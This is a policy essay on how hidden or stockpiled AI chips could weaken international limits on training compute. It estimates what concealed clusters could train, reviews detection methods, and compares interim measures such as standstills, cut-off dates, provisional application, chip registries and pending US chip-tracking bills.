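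How much extra buying to expect depends on what the limit covers. The clearest past cases, refrigerant gases and high-bandwidth memory, involved limits on sales, so a buyer who waited lost the chance to buy. But a limit on training runs makes very large clusters less valuable, so an honest company that expected one might buy fewer chips. Extra chips would mainly help buyers who planned to cheat or expected the agreement to collapse.

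Limited supply also restricts hoarding. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a company that wants to double its order has to outbid other customers, and hoarding mostly moves chips from one owner to another. Money is also getting tighter. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

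These constraints make a worldwide rush unlikely, but they would not stop a single determined buyer. At the release price, 10,000 H100s cost $340 million. In 2026, Nvidia is expected to produce the equivalent computing power of 10,000 H100s every four hours.

### Storing and hiding chips

A chip in a warehouse draws no power and gives off no heat, so satellites and electricity meters cannot reveal it. It also does no computing. To use it, the owner has to plug it in and then hide the power supply and cooling, which are easier to hide at a smaller site. *How to Catch a GPU* compares sites of three sizes.

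| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What an outsider would see | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

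Inspectors could visit every known site in the first row. For the smallest sites, they would also have to consider the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as 100 chips.

A government could split a large stock among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, and train a single model across 20 of them. In their example, this costs 30% more than training at one site, which they think a government would accept. The power wouldn't have to come from the public grid. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

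Most AI chips belong to companies that would struggle to hide them. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies' share of AI computing rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Researchers can identify the owners of about 78% of all AI chips, but not always the buildings the chips are in. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, which covers only the largest sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. A government could require companies to report the other sites.

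That leaves about 4.5 million chips without a traced owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of them to China as a whole and the other 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Governments could also look for missing chips by comparing total production with what owners declare. Officials could add up total production because so few factories make AI chips. But even a 1% error in a total of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Public totals are less accurate than that, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has to combine different kinds of data for different chip designers. Manufacturers' own records would be better, but they wouldn't show where a chip went after its first sale.

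### How long a stock stays useful

AI chips usually last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. If one chip in five fails or leaves service each year, a buyer who acquired 10,000 chips at the start of four-year talks would have about 4,100 left at the end. By then, new chips would do the same work with less than a sixth of the electricity.

This is a strong reason for a company not to keep idle chips, but it matters much less to a government with a secret project. Running 10,000 H100s for 290 days takes about 70 gigawatt-hours, which costs $7 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 2% of the chips' purchase price. A stored chip may also last longer than one in constant use, and it still runs at the same speed after better chips come onto the market.

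Because chips age, a hoarder who expects a limit in four years does better to wait until the last year, when the same money buys newer and faster chips. Waiting is risky if the limit might arrive early, or if governments might backdate the cut-off to include purchases made before the agreement is signed.

### Reaching chips already sold

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that suppliers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his design needs, and that governments might be unable to refit or even locate them. Someone could always use these chips to train a model unobserved, so the system could reliably detect only training runs too large for them. Consumer graphics cards raise that minimum size slightly, but they exchange data with other chips too slowly to be a good substitute. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does so at 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for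 the H100.

Shavit expected the older chips to matter less as hardware improved. But the number of AI chips grew from hundreds of thousands in 2023 to about 20 million by late 2025, and few of those have features that a rival government would trust.

A regime can still reach chips that have no special features if its inspectors can enter the building and monitor the chips externally. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could refit existing chips with better security in one to two years, if governments already know where the chips are. Export controls cannot reach chips already sold, because they give the seller's government no access to a foreign data centre, but an agreement that includes inspections is much less limited in this way.

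The remaining problem is owners who want to keep their chips secret. Besides using sales records and whistleblowers, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems and having undercover police pose as chip dealers. Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips or move them to a monitored site. Buying 100,000 H100s at their release price would cost $3.4 billion, but owners planning a secret training run would be the least likely to sell.

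Finding the chips also takes time. Under Scher and colleagues' timetable, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those above 16 by the second year. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in 29 days. The owner of a cluster of just under 1,000 H100s could therefore finish three banned runs before the day-100 deadline. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged timetable gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

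### Whether new chips would swamp the old ones

One reply to the pessimistic argument is that old chips soon become a small part of the total. Suppose a regime tracks every new chip but, at worst, doesn't know where any existing chip is. If production keeps growing fast enough to double the total every nine months, the untracked share after *t* months is 2^(−t/9), or about 16% after two years.

The share falls much more slowly if the regime restricts production.

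| Years after the regime begins | Production keeps growing | Factories only replace old chips | Production stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 51% | 100% |

The middle column assumes that one chip in five leaves service each year and that a tracked chip replaces it. If inspectors found 90% of the old chips at the start, every figure would be a tenth as large. The untracked share would then fall from 10% to 1.6% in two years if production kept growing. If production stopped, the share would stay at 10%, because tracked and untracked chips would wear out at the same rate.

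The strictest regime is thus the most exposed to an existing stock. This is a problem for Scher and colleagues, whose draft lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production. They want to limit "breakout", in which a country openly leaves the agreement and trains a dangerous model before others can respond. A country with a million H100s under inspection, for example, could expel the inspectors and match the largest training runs of 2026 in about 38 days. But if a cap kept the declared stock small, undeclared chips would remain a large share of the total.

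Scher and colleagues reject the reply about new chips for a different reason. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 40 million chips or a billion.

They are right if the aim is to stop anyone from building a particular kind of model, but the share matters more if the aim is to stop a cheat from getting ahead. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre doubles every seven months. A developer with 10,000 hidden chips has less than 1% of the computing power of the largest site today and, at that rate, would have less than 0.1% in two years. But under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same developer could do a run 100 times as large as any lawful one.

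### What a hidden stock could do

An H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at full speed, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed perform 4 × 10^18. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The table shows the same calculation for other stocks of chips and for Scher and colleagues' two thresholds, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
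|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate times about 60% shorter because they assume that developers use faster, less precise arithmetic and keep the chips busy half the time. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, which is one reason their proposed agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

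The same arithmetic can be used to estimate Shavit's lower bound. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If a regime cannot account for 10,000 H100s that someone could connect, it cannot rule out a run of about 10^26 FLOP within a year. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for all but about 80 H100s.

Whether an owner can connect the missing chips matters as much as how many there are. If all the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China ran a single job, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five days. But the chips are spread across many companies, and most are probably in commercial use. A government would have to gather them, or link many sites, without employees or customers noticing.

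The owner of a hidden stock could also start from an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days.

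Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two that would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and one that would ban it above 10^25. The owner of 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 but only 29 days to reach 10^25. A high limit is therefore much less vulnerable to a small stockpile, although it also permits more powerful models.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would not produce the world's most capable model today, because the largest runs of 2026 are 13 times as big. To match one of them in 290 days, a cheat would need about 130,000 hidden H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* says even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal at a single site.

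### Better algorithms lower the bar

A cheat needs fewer and fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing required for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued, a developer would need fewer H100s each year to match the abilities of today's largest models with 290 days of computing.

| Date | H100s needed |
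|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 130,000 |
| End of 2027 | 43,000 |
| End of 2028 | 14,000 |
| End of 2029 | 4,800 |
| End of 2030 | 1,600 |

On this trend, the number of chips required falls below 10,000 in about two years and four months, well before four-year talks would end. A site with 10,000 chips is roughly the smallest that satellites find reliably. If the truly dangerous abilities required ten times as much computing as today's largest runs, that drop would come about two years later.

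The trend also makes an ageing stock more useful for reaching any fixed level of ability, even though the stock loses commercial value as better chips come out. If a fifth of the chips fail each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the remaining chips can do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock could a year before. After four years, the 41% of chips still working could do about 33 times what the full stock could at the start.

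This estimate is an average over past years, and progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut computing needs by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and Thiergart think AI systems that do AI research could make algorithms improve faster still. But a limit might slow the improvement, since researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest models.

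Shavit suggested that governments could respond by gradually lowering the size above which they monitor training runs. A limit of 10^26 FLOP today would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years to forbid the same abilities. But the number of untracked chips still determines how small a run the regime can detect. If 10,000 chips remained untracked, the new limit would be about one hundredth of the lowest limit inspectors could enforce. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms.

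Better algorithms help lawful developers too. Scher and Thiergart note that those with the most computing power may continue to have the most capable models. Governments that only wanted to supervise the most advanced models of the day could therefore concentrate on the largest clusters and worry less about old chips. This would not work if the aim was to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, because even a developer far behind the leaders could exceed that level.

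### Which regimes a stock would weaken

Stockpiles would not defeat every compute regime. Most AI chips belong to large companies that governments can identify, and inspectors can monitor even chips that lack built-in security features. If a regime lets chip production grow, it will soon cover most of the world's computing power. Rules that require owners of large clusters to register them or report big jobs would still be useful if a million chips were missing.

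Export controls can also work despite a stockpile when their purpose is to keep a rival behind. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 1.7% of the world's estimated total at the end of 2026. If the total keeps doubling every nine months, they will be about 0.3% two years later. They give Chinese developers a substantial benefit now, but that benefit will shrink unless smugglers keep bringing in more.

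Stockpiled chips do seriously weaken regimes that set a low, fixed limit on training or stop chip production. A limit of 10^24 FLOP fails if inspectors miss one working cluster of 100 H100s for ten months, while a limit of 10^26 FLOP fails only if they miss 10,000 H100s for that long. Current detection methods could therefore enforce the higher limit if nobody is hiding chips, but not if a government is determined to hide them.

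This version depends much more on hiding chips than on buying them early. A company that bought a million extra chips and declared them all would make inspections more expensive and breakout faster, but inspectors could still watch the chips. A government that never stockpiled but hid 10,000 of the chips it ordinarily buys would do more to undermine a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

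## Measures that can take effect before a treaty does

Suppliers have not yet sold most of the chips that a limit would have to cover four years from now, so governments that want a limit have good reason to act while they negotiate a treaty. Some measures need only national law, while others need an agreement with a rival that falls short of a treaty.

### A standstill during the talks

In a standstill, both sides stop adding to what they are negotiating over until the talks succeed or collapse. Iran and six world powers agreed to one in November 2013. In return for limited sanctions relief, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted or converted its more highly enriched stock, and installed no more centrifuges. International inspectors visited its two enrichment plants every day. The freeze started eight weeks after the deal, and the parties extended it repeatedly until the full agreement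 replaced it in January 2016.

Iran's nuclear standstill could start quickly because inspectors were already working in its plants. Nobody inspects data centres like this, so a standstill on AI computing would have to cover something visible from outside. The United States and China could, for example, each promise not to start building any AI data centre above 100 megawatts, enough to power about 100,000 H100 chips. Satellites would easily spot construction on that scale.

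Companies could still put faster chips into their existing buildings during a freeze. A freeze would also preserve the American lead while it lasted, so China would probably want something in return, as Iran did. Whichever side liked the freeze better would have less reason to finish the talks.

### A cut-off date in the past

Negotiators can also set a cutoff date before the treaty is signed, so that only what a party had done or owned by then counts in its favour. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments signed the treaty in July 1968, when it was already too late to gain that status by rushing to test. The cutoff kept the number of nuclear-weapon states under the treaty at five, but it could not stop India from testing in 1974 or from staying outside the treaty, which India could then have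 joined only by giving up its weapons option.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, set each country's allowance as a percentage of its production and consumption in a baseline year, 1986. Making more gas in 1988 therefore did not increase a country's allowance. The negotiators made an exception for factories under construction or contract before September 1987, but only if national law had provided for them by the start of that year.

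Suppose governments sign an agreement on AI chips at the end of 2030 and choose the end of 2026 as the cut-off date. If each country could keep only the computing power it had on that date, at recent growth rates owners would have to switch off about 97% of their capacity, and few governments would accept that. It would be easier to set a larger total and divide it according to the shares held on that date. If the agreement allowed 400 million H100-equivalents worldwide, a company that held 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2026 could use 4 million of them, however many it had bought since.

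China would object to this because the date would fix its share of computing while it was behind. Pakistan has the same objection to a ban on producing fissile material. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar complaint by giving developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

A cut-off also requires a record of who owned what on that date. Governments may not want to publish their inventories of data centres, since an attacker could use them to choose targets. Each government could instead keep its inventory secret and publish a short mathematical fingerprint of the file. If it changed the file before handing it over years later, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint would not show whether the original inventory was accurate.

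### Whether a cut-off sets off a rush

Announcing a cutoff date might cause the rush to buy AI chips that it is meant to prevent. Announcements of future dates have led to similar rushes before, in American nuclear testing in 1958 and in European imports of refrigerant gases in 2014.

A cut-off date that has already passed removes the incentive to buy chips early, but only if buyers believe governments will stick to it. Suppose a chip costs $34,000, and a limit would double the value of any chip its owner may lawfully use to $68,000. A chip above the owner's allowance would sell for only $17,000. If the buyer thinks the cut-off will hold with probability *p*, an extra chip is worth 68,000 − 51,000*p* dollars on average, so buying early is profitable unless *p* is at least two thirds. A vague remark by one government about backdating would not persuade many buyers that the probability was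 that high.

Governments could make the date more credible by announcing it jointly before talks begin and starting to collect records at once. If they leave the date to the negotiators, it will probably leak before it arrives. Even a credible date would deter only buyers who mean to declare their chips, because those who plan to hide them don't need an allowance.

The MATCH Act, a bill to restrict chipmaking equipment, would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That notice could give Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking machines, as they did during a similar wait in 2023.

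### Starting before entry into force

Signatories can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed most world trade after the Second World War, operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application can also let inspections start quickly. Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in September 2013, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally took effect there.

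Applying a treaty on AI chips provisionally could eliminate the wait between signature and entry into force, which was more than four years for most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's first members. But a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join. National law also limits what a government can apply early. An American president could share data that the government already held, but would probably need Congress to pass a law before foreign inspectors could enter private data centres.

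A preparatory commission can build the inspectorate before the treaty takes effect. The signatories fund the commission, which hires staff, buys equipment and writes procedures but has no right to inspect anyone. The commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty has done this since 1996, and its stations recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

No agency inspects AI computing yet, so it would help if governments started preparing for inspections before they sign a treaty. The United States and China could set up a small joint technical commission when talks open. The commission could take over the pilot tests of monitoring equipment, agree on the forms for declaring chips, and rehearse inspections at a data centre whose owner volunteers.

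### A framework first, limits later

The ozone agreements came in two steps. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but they did not limit any gas. The Montreal Protocol added limits 30 months later. Members could also vote to tighten the limits on gases the protocol already covered, and the result bound everyone without a new round of ratification. By 1990 they had agreed to phase out the main gases completely.

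A framework convention on AI computing could define "AI chip", create the technical body and settle how members would vote to change thresholds. A protocol would then set the limit on training runs. The voting rule would be especially useful because better algorithms will keep making any fixed FLOP limit obsolete.

The climate talks are a less encouraging precedent. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Protecting the ozone layer was easier because a few companies made the gases that damaged it and could sell substitutes. A few companies also make AI chips, but they have no harmless substitute for customers who want to train very large models. If governments took as long to limit AI as they did with Kyoto, a framework would mainly give them a reason to postpone the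 hard decisions.

### Matched unilateral steps

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take similar weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to respond but didn't wait for an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev announced comparable steps eight days later. The American withdrawal was complete by July 1992. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate.

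Moving this quickly meant that neither country could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises. Bush could accept the risk of incomplete withdrawals because the United States no longer had much use for the weapons. He also worried that the Soviet Union was breaking up while thousands of warheads were spread across its republics, so even a partial Soviet response would make Americans safer.

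A government could try the same with computing by delaying one very large data centre and inviting its rival to delay one too. Small steps limit the loss if the rival does nothing. In the earlier two-state example, a state that holds back while the other races loses one point. If it instead holds back in ten equal steps and stops when the other fails to match one, it loses only a tenth of a point.

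The rival also has a reason to keep taking steps. Each side gains 0.2 points from every step that both take. A state that skips a step the other has taken gains an extra 0.1, but it forgoes the 0.2 it would have gained from each later step. Cheating becomes attractive again when few steps remain.

All of this assumes that each side can see what the other has done. When it can't, interim steps may reward the side that cheats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which its rivals had no right to inspect. A mutual promise to stop training runs above 10^26 FLOP would carry the same danger, since a government could break it in an ordinary data centre that looked no different from outside. Until inspectors can check such a promise, governments would do better to trade steps that satellites can confirm, or that would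 be worth taking even if the other side cheated.

### American bills on tracking chips

A national registry that records where chips go is a step of that second kind. Sellers would report the serial number and buyer of every AI chip, and owners would report when they moved, resold or scrapped one. The United States could start with the few cloud companies that own most of the chips. If sales keep growing as they have, even a registry that opened two years into four-year talks would record most of the chips in use when the talks ended.

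Congress is closer to requiring location checks on exported chips than a domestic registry. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The text is dated 8 December, and Congress was on track to pass it within days. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill, but testimony on smuggling by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since increased support in both parties.

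The Chip Security Act is the most relevant to a future agreement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, sets out the deadlines in the committee's version:

| Step | Latest date after enactment | If enacted in December 2026 |
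|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic security mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report signs of diversion or tampering | 1 year | December 2027 |
| The Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| The department may require the stronger mechanisms | About 4 years | December 2030 |

The department could choose among several basic mechanisms, including location signals from chips and visits to count them. Rehman objects that the visits need only be "periodic". An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could bring chips back for the count, or move suspicious equipment out. The original bill of May 2025 gave the department only 180 days for the first two steps.

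The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. At the end of November, it said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for American audits, Faisal reports.

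The committee's version also lets the department record the location and user of every exported chip. This record would be the closest American equivalent to a registry, but keeping it would be optional. It would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, so the government could have better records of chips in Malaysia than of chips in Virginia. China would be very unlikely to accept such a record as an American baseline declaration.

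The Biden administration tried to collect information about computing clusters at home. Its 2023 executive order told companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. The following year the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. The November 2026 rule on rented chips requires foreign data centres to check on some of their customers, but it doesn't create a general duty to report.

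### European and Chinese counterparts

To improve energy efficiency, the European Union already collects yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s. Operators report electricity, water and some measures of computing capacity, but they don't have to list their AI chips, and data centres used only for defence are exempt. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or after they learn that it will. Regulators therefore receive information about data centres and about models, but not about which chips trained which model.

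In May 2025, China's industry ministry published a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers and link the country's public computing capacity by 2028. The plan is meant to help customers find spare capacity. It might also give the government much of the information needed for a declaration, though probably not about military sites or smuggled chips.

China is hostile to American tracking of chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would probably accept two national registries with a common format more readily than American software in its data centres.

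### A plan in six stages

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which such measures build up in stages to their proposed agreement between the United States and China. They do not give dates for the stages.

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The two leaders renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governments start tracking chips and researching verification. |
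| 2. Communication | Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly lists of major AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. |
| 3. Commitments | The two governments negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are used. |
| 4. Agreement | The limits and inspections take effect, and other countries join. |
| 5. Research | Countries work on how to develop superintelligence safely. |
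| 6. Superintelligence | Countries put the solutions into practice and keep the safeguards. |

The diplomacy of 2026 has produced parts of the first two stages. Trump and Xi have an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which resembles the declaration in stage 1, and the planned channel for AI incidents belongs in stage 2. Exchanging the lists of data centres would be a much bigger step. Each government could compare the other's list with satellite images, and the lists could later become the first draft of a baseline declaration.

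Notice of training runs has a Cold War precedent. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Radar and satellites can detect an unannounced launch, but a secret training run gives no such signal. In stage 2, a government that announced its runs honestly would reveal its progress to its rival without knowing whether the rival was doing the same.

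The hardest step is from stage 2 to stage 3, where the governments would have to accept limits. Guest forecast four years of talks, and almost all of that time would be spent on this step.

### Finding and gathering the chips

Under the same plan, by Scher and colleagues, governments would supervise existing chips once the agreement took effect. Every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored building. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as answering users' questions.

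Much of the work would come before a treaty took effect. Governments would be watching clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and would have secure buildings ready for chips that had to move. AI companies could install cameras and devices that limit the flow of data between chips, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

On the first day, officials would go to every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stop anyone from removing chips, and would use aircraft to monitor the sites. Most of these data centres could keep operating where they are. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres have enough power for that many chips, so sending two international inspectors to each would take 670 to 2,650 people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had 138 inspectors when it started. National officials would therefore have to do most of the work at first,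 or a preparatory commission would have to recruit far more inspectors than that organisation did.

Inspectors would also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to monitored buildings, and inspectors would accompany the chips. Governments could offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated, and buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them in secret.

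Manufacturers could also bundle location tracking with the security updates for a chip's built-in software. Owners could refuse the updates, so the tracking would catch careless individuals more often than it would catch governments.

Scher and colleagues would allow two years to register the smallest clusters, which is long enough for some owners to finish a banned training run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, would give governments only 120 days to gather all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It also forbids splitting a cluster to get below the threshold. Governments would find the shorter deadline very hard to meet for clusters that fit in a single room, unless national registries already listed them.

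Both drafts cover chips regardless of when their owners bought them. This gives owners less reason to stockpile openly than a cut-off date would, because any extra chips would be monitored like all the others.

### Which steps need a rival's consent

A government can take several of these steps alone.

| Measure | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Registry and data-centre reporting at home | Nobody abroad |
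| First move in a series of matched steps | Nobody abroad, though the rival has to respond for the series to continue |
| Location checks on exported chips | No rival government, but buyers can refuse the chips |
| Cut-off date | None to announce it; the rival's to make it binding on the rival |
| Standstill | Both rivals |
| Framework convention, provisional application or preparatory commission | Every state that takes part |

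A domestic registry of AI chips is the best candidate for a first measure. It does not slow a country's own developers, so a rival gains nothing by refusing to copy it. The government can keep the entries secret until an agreement is in place that uses them. American companies would object to the paperwork and the risk of leaks, but they already have to know where their chips are. The longer the government waits, the more chips officials will later have to trace through old invoices.
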